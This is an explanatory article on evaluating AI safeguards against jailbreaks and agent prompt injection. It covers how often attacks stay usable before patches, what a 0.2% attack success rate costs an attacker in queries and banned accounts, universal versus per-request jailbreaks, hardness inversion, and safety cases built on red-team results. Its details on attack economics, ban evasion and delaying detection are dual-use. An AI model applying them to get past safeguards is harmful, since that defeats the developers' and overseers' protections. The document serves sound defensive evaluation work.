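If k groups search continuously and use each attack as soon as they find it, the share of time with a working attack is 1 − e^(−kD/F). If they save spare attacks until the current one fails, the share is kD/F, capped at 100%. A single group gains little from continuous searching, but many groups together can have a working attack most of the time, even if the developer patches every attack within two days. Saved attacks are less useful if a patch for one also stops others, which is another reason to train filters on many variants.

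Real values of F may be much smaller than ten days. Peng and colleagues note that outsiders publicly broke one leading language-model defense within hours of its release. If breaking a model takes seven hours, as in the harder of the two cases in the FAR.AI talk, and a patch takes a day, a working attack exists 77% of the time.

D is often hard to reduce because it includes the time before anyone notices the attack. If a patch takes one day but the attack goes unnoticed for 20, then D is 21, and with F = 10 the attack works 68% of the time. Attackers can delay detection by using an attack sparingly. For a model whose parameters are already public, D has no limit, because the developer can't patch other people's copies.

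The share of time also measures only some kinds of harm. It suits a spam filter, where the damage grows with every hour that an attack works. Someone who wants to steal one file or get one dangerous answer may need only a few minutes. With F = 10, reducing D from 2 to 1 increases the number of working attacks found each year from about 30 to about 33, because each search starts a day earlier.

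## What should an evaluation state and measure?

Suppose a company reports that 0.2% of attacks on its chatbot succeed. A reader needs to know the threat model to interpret that figure, because an attacker who wants a hundred forbidden answers might have to spend about $150 or about $12,500, depending on facts that the percentage doesn't include.

The table lists eight things an evaluation should declare. The middle column gives an example of each for a hypothetical chatbot that anyone can use online, and the last column gives a suitable measure for each.

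| What to declare | Invented chatbot | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Detailed answers to 100 forbidden requests | Share of requests answered, and how much detail counts as an answer |
| Access | Text replies and a public description of the safeguards | A separate result for each level of access |
| Order of moves | Attackers design their attacks after the safeguards are final | Success of adapted attacks next to that of fixed ones |
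| Starting point | The requests are given, but attackers choose the wording | Success on each request, not only on the easiest |
| Attempts and cost | Each query succeeds 0.2% of the time | Success within k attempts, and cost to first success |
| Reuse of successes | Attackers can try a successful prompt on other requests | Share of requests that the best single attack covers |
| Accounts | A ban after about 20 queries, and $5 for a new account | Accounts used per success |
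| Memory and patching | Bans depend on earlier queries, and the company patches attacks it finds | Time to patch, and success of variants afterwards |

The goal has to include a standard for what counts as success. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) scores testers' results from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the same model without safeguards. Whether testers know the right answer in advance also matters, because a tester who knows it can spot a wrong reply and try again, while a novice might act on the wrong reply and lose weeks. Clymer and colleagues withhold the answers from their testers but let them submit as often as a rate limit allows and tell them each score. This feedback gives testers more help than a real novice would have, so the test is more likely to overstate the danger than understate it.

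An evaluation also has to state which system it tested. In a September 2026 system card, a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 mishandled single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website improved the results, so a test on the website would be a poor guide to how the model behaves without them.

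### What a 0.2% success rate costs

If each query to the invented chatbot has an independent 0.2% chance of success, the first success takes 1/0.002 = 500 queries on average. At 20 queries per account, an attacker needs 25 accounts, which cost $125 at $5 each. The exact average is slightly higher, at $127, because attackers rarely use up their last account. Half of attackers succeed by the time they have spent $90, but one in ten spends more than $290.

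The chance of success within k attempts is about 4% when k is 20, the number of queries one account allows, and 63% when k is 500. A company that tests only 20 queries per request could truthfully report that attacks failed on 96% of requests.

How much the attacker gets for the $125 depends on whether the successful prompt is universal. If it works on all 100 requests, the attacker pays for the search once, and the other 99 answers take one query each, which uses up about five more accounts. If each request needs its own attack, the attacker pays for the search 100 times.

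| | One attack works on every request | Each request needs a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success per query during the search | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Cost of the first answer | $125 | $125 |
| Cost of all 100 answers | About $150 | $12,500 |

Someone who resells the answers for $20 each starts making a profit with the seventh answer in the first case, but loses $105 on every answer in the second. As in the example of ten prompts and ten requests, testers can't tell the two cases apart from the average success rate, but they can with little extra work by trying every successful prompt on the other 99 requests.

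Patching limits how many answers an attacker gets from a universal prompt. Suppose the company blocks the prompt two days after its first use. An attacker who can use only three answers a day gets six for about $126, or $21 each. One who collects 50 a day has all 100 by then. An evaluation should therefore report both the time to patch and how many harmful answers an attacker can get before the patch arrives.

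Even the 500-query figure can be hard to establish. A tester who makes 500 queries has a 37% chance of seeing no success. Zero successes in 500 queries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, the first success would cost about $42. The tester should report the 0.6% upper limit along with the zero.

#### Measuring bans without banning the testers

If the company exempts its testers from bans, it will find the 500 queries but miss the 25 accounts. If it bans them, they will spend much of their time opening accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks, and the results will vary more. Clymer and colleagues suggest running two tests. In the main one, the company doesn't ban testers, but it tells them when it would have and adds a penalty to the time they have spent, so they still have a reason to avoid bans.

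A separate team determines the length of the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the company's identity checks. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use. If a new account takes half an hour, the 24 bans in the example add 12 hours to the attack. For an attacker with little money but plenty of time, those hours may be a better measure than the $125.

### Signs of a weak evaluation

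Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for reported robustness results in which an attacker with more options appears to do worse than one with fewer. Their examples are a defense that looks more robust to white-box attacks than to black-box attacks, and one that looks more robust to an attacker who accepts any wrong answer than to one who needs a particular wrong answer.

A white-box attacker can also run any black-box search, so the best white-box attack must fool a classifier at least as often as the best black-box attack. Suppose a black-box search fools a classifier on 40 of 100 images and a white-box search fools it on 25. The white-box error is then at least 40%, and if the two searches together fool the classifier on 52 different images, it is at least 52%. The white-box search got stuck at 25%, perhaps because the defense masks its gradients.

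The same check works for anything that gives an attacker more freedom. Success shouldn't fall when testers allow larger changes to an image, more queries or more knowledge of the defense. If it does, testers should count each image or request as broken when any permitted attack broke it, and then look for the reason for the drop. A small drop can be due to chance. For example, if two attacks each have a 50% success rate, their results on separate samples of 100 requests will typically differ by about seven percentage points. Running both attacks on the same requests makes the comparison more precise.

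An evaluation that shows no inversion can also be weak, because both attacks may be poor. Testers should therefore plot attack success against effort. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the final success rate depends as much on the budget as on the defense.

#### The case of adversarial logit pairing

The defense in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) shows how much the budget can matter. It trains an image classifier on ordinary images and attacked copies, and penalizes the classifier when its logits (the raw scores it gives to each class) differ between the two versions. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel value, the paper claimed 27.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 1.5% for the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues.

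In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye tested the models that the defense's developers had released. Running the developers' own attack code with 100 gradient steps instead of the default 20 lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote a standard attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time. When any wrong label counted as a success for the attack, accuracy was 0.1%.

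Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual images and found that the defense sometimes made it bumpier. Attacks that followed the gradient needed more steps to find the harmful changes, but those changes still existed. Another 2018 paper states this explanation in its title, *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*.

The developers accepted the result for the released models but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from other, unreleased ones. The 0.6% result therefore shows that the method can produce a model that looks robust against a 20-step attack but isn't robust to stronger ones, without proving that the original measurement was wrong.

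Gilmer and colleagues doubt that better searches will solve the problem entirely, because finding the exact worst case is computationally intractable in general. They recommend also testing a defense on kinds of changes its developers did not use in training, such as new backgrounds or rotations. Performance on these changes is a less ambitious target than worst-case robustness, but it can be measured more reliably.

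### When is a robust model worth its lost accuracy?

As with the leading CIFAR-10 model, the answer depends on the share q of inputs that attackers send. A defense that loses a points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains b points under attack gives more correct answers overall when

$$q > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The 7.1% threshold in Gilmer and colleagues' critique comes from a chart in the logit pairing paper. The chart relied on an attack with only ten steps, and it was out of date almost immediately because Engstrom and colleagues published their attack in July 2018, the same month as the critique.

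The table estimates how the stronger attack changes the threshold. If the undefended model gets nothing right under attack and the defense gains the claimed 27.9 points, a threshold of 7.1% implies a loss of about 2.1 points on ordinary images. The table keeps that loss fixed and changes only the accuracy under attack. The last column treats an error under attack as ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, which multiplies b by ten.

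| Accuracy under attack | Share of attacks needed | Share needed if errors under attack are ten times as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 27.9%, as claimed | 7.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.6%, attacker needs a chosen label | 78% | 26% |
| 0.1%, attacker accepts any wrong label | 96% | 68% |

A company could justify the defense at its claimed accuracy if one input in 14 were an attack, but at the accuracy Engstrom and colleagues measured, most inputs would have to be attacks. Overestimating robustness therefore makes a defense look worthwhile for products that attackers rarely target.

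Whoever runs the product decides how to weigh the harm of each kind of error, and either kind can be worse. Gilmer and colleagues point out that losing an important email to the spam filter is worse than letting one spam message through. For such a filter, errors on ordinary inputs should count for more, which raises the threshold.

Vassilev and colleagues recommend comparing defenses on a chart of accuracy against robustness. A model is on the Pareto front if no other model is at least as good on both and better on one. The front excludes clearly inferior models but doesn't show which of the rest to use, and it can include a model that nobody should choose. In the 2018 chart, the model trained with Mądry and colleagues' method was on the front because it was more accurate on ordinary images than the logit pairing model and more robust than the undefended one, but at each attack rate, one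 or the other of those two models did better.

In an invented example, model A classifies 80% of ordinary images and 0% of attacked ones correctly, model B 79% and 2%, and model C 78% and 28%. Neither A nor C beats B on both counts, yet B is never the best choice. Choosing between A and C by a coin toss for each image would give 79% and 14%, which matches B on ordinary images and beats it on attacked ones. Whatever share of images is attacked, either A or C must do at least as well as the coin toss, because the coin toss's accuracy is the average of theirs.

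### What official guidance asks for

Vassilev and colleagues (2025) classify attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which covers the first few rows of the declaration table. They complain that results from different papers routinely can't be compared because they rest on different assumptions, and they ask researchers who propose a defense to try to break it themselves. They deliberately leave open how an organization should decide whether a system is safe enough to use.

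The report gives a reason to measure how much effort an attack takes as well as whether it succeeds. It cites a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt can trigger that behavior. If so, no amount of testing can show that a model is free of jailbreaks. Testing can still help developers make attacks take more effort than most would-be attackers are willing or able to put in, but developers can check whether they have done this only by measuring that effort.

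The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, focuses on the process. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer assumes.
2. Describe the safeguards, including those that restrict access and those that keep the others working over time.
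3. Collect evidence that they work, with outsiders either running tests or reviewing the developer's results.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The second step matters for the invented chatbot because it includes bans and patches, which a test of the model alone would miss. The fourth matters because a success rate can go out of date. The principles set no limit on the acceptable success rate, and a developer could follow all five steps with a weak search. UK AISI does recommend sharing the final justification with outsiders, who could then object to the search.

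The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives more specific advice on prompt injection in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The report describes tests from January 2025 on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now long out of date. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI staff then developed new attacks on some of the agent's office tasks and tried them on others they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Testing on separate tasks shows whether an attack works beyond the examples used to design it. The new attacks also worked in three other settings, including banking and travel.

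CAISI also repeated attacks with five different malicious goals. Their average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. The rise was limited because malicious tasks differ in difficulty, as forbidden requests do. An average over tasks hides these differences and how serious the successes are. CAISI advises reporting each task separately, because tricking an agent into sending a harmless email is much less serious than getting it to run a malicious program.

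CAISI's later post, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, reports that in the 13-model contest that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed, attacks developed on the more robust models tended to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way around. A tester who wants to know how many models a single attack can break should therefore start with attacks that beat the most robust model. Replaying attacks developed on a weak model would make the others look safer than they are.

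### From test results to a safety case

A safety case is an argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit in a given setting. Clymer and colleagues wrote one for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The novice works alone, has less than $30,000 and spends more than two weeks on the attempt.

Their main measurement is a curve showing how many harmful requests a tester gets answered after a given amount of time spent evading the safeguards. The next step converts this delay into risk. Let Q be the number of requests per day that a novice would make without safeguards, and E(r) the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. If p_pre and p_post are the chances of causing the harm without and with safeguards, then

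$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

In this model, safeguards only make the answers take longer to get. Once the attacker has them, the plan is as likely to work as it would be without safeguards. Suppose a project needs 60 answers and a novice can use three a day, so it takes 20 days without safeguards. If the novice first spends ten days finding a universal jailbreak, the project takes 30 days. If getting past the safeguards takes a separate day of work for each request, it takes 80. A novice willing to spend six weeks would finish the 30-day project but give up on the 80-day one.

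To get a yearly risk, the developer multiplies the expected number of attempts by the damage from a success and by the average chance of success:

$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage, and f_T describes how long different novices are willing to keep going. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant. The result is the extra harm the assistant causes, which is closer to what a decision-maker needs than a success rate.

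#### Patching in the safety case

The hypothetical developer patches known jailbreaks every 24 hours. A tester who found a universal jailbreak could make every request on the list before the next patch, although a real novice could use only a few answers that day. So in the test, the developer also patches after every three answered requests. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, there will be too few cases to measure patching well. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variants of each jailbreak and giving them to different testers to see how far each tester gets.

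They also simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because the harmful projects themselves take months. A developer who promises to respond within one month would be in time. They call the one-month figure arbitrary, and it would be far too slow for harms that take only a few days or a few answers, which they leave to future work.

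#### How much the numbers can support

The argument depends heavily on expert guesses about the number of attackers, their patience and the damage they could do. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is usually better than none and that the developer can choose cautious values. Too much caution, however, may lead a developer to restrict a safe product.

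The formula for yearly risk also treats attempts as independent, so it leaves out the danger that one person publishes a jailbreak and hundreds of others copy it. The simulation partly corrects for this by giving the jailbreak to everyone at once.

The result also depends on how good the testers are. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to hire people who have a record of breaking safeguards and own no shares in the company, and to pay them for successes. Testers should be able to buy jailbreaks and search online for them, as real attackers can, and testing should continue after release. These conditions make it harder to pass off a weak search as evidence of safety, though a motivated team can still miss an attack.

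### What developers report in 2026

Anthropic's recent system cards give more of this information than a single success rate would. One of its 2026 cards has separate sections on outside testers, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, in which Anthropic invites people to attack the system. The November card for Mythos 5.2 also has a section on prompt injection, according to the contents of the blog review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

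In its June card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Such a result helps a buyer choose between models, but it doesn't show what resources an attack would require or whether the attacker could reuse it.

The meaning of a success rate depends on how many attempts it covers. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the June card, reports an adaptive attack success rate of 0.41% for the new model in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of single attempts that succeed and every attempt has the same chance, an attacker needs about 244 attempts on average and succeeds within 200 attempts in 56% of scenarios. If 0.41% is instead the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeds, the same assumption gives an average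 of about 49,000 attempts. A reader needs the success rates for both one attempt and 200 attempts to know which interpretation is correct.
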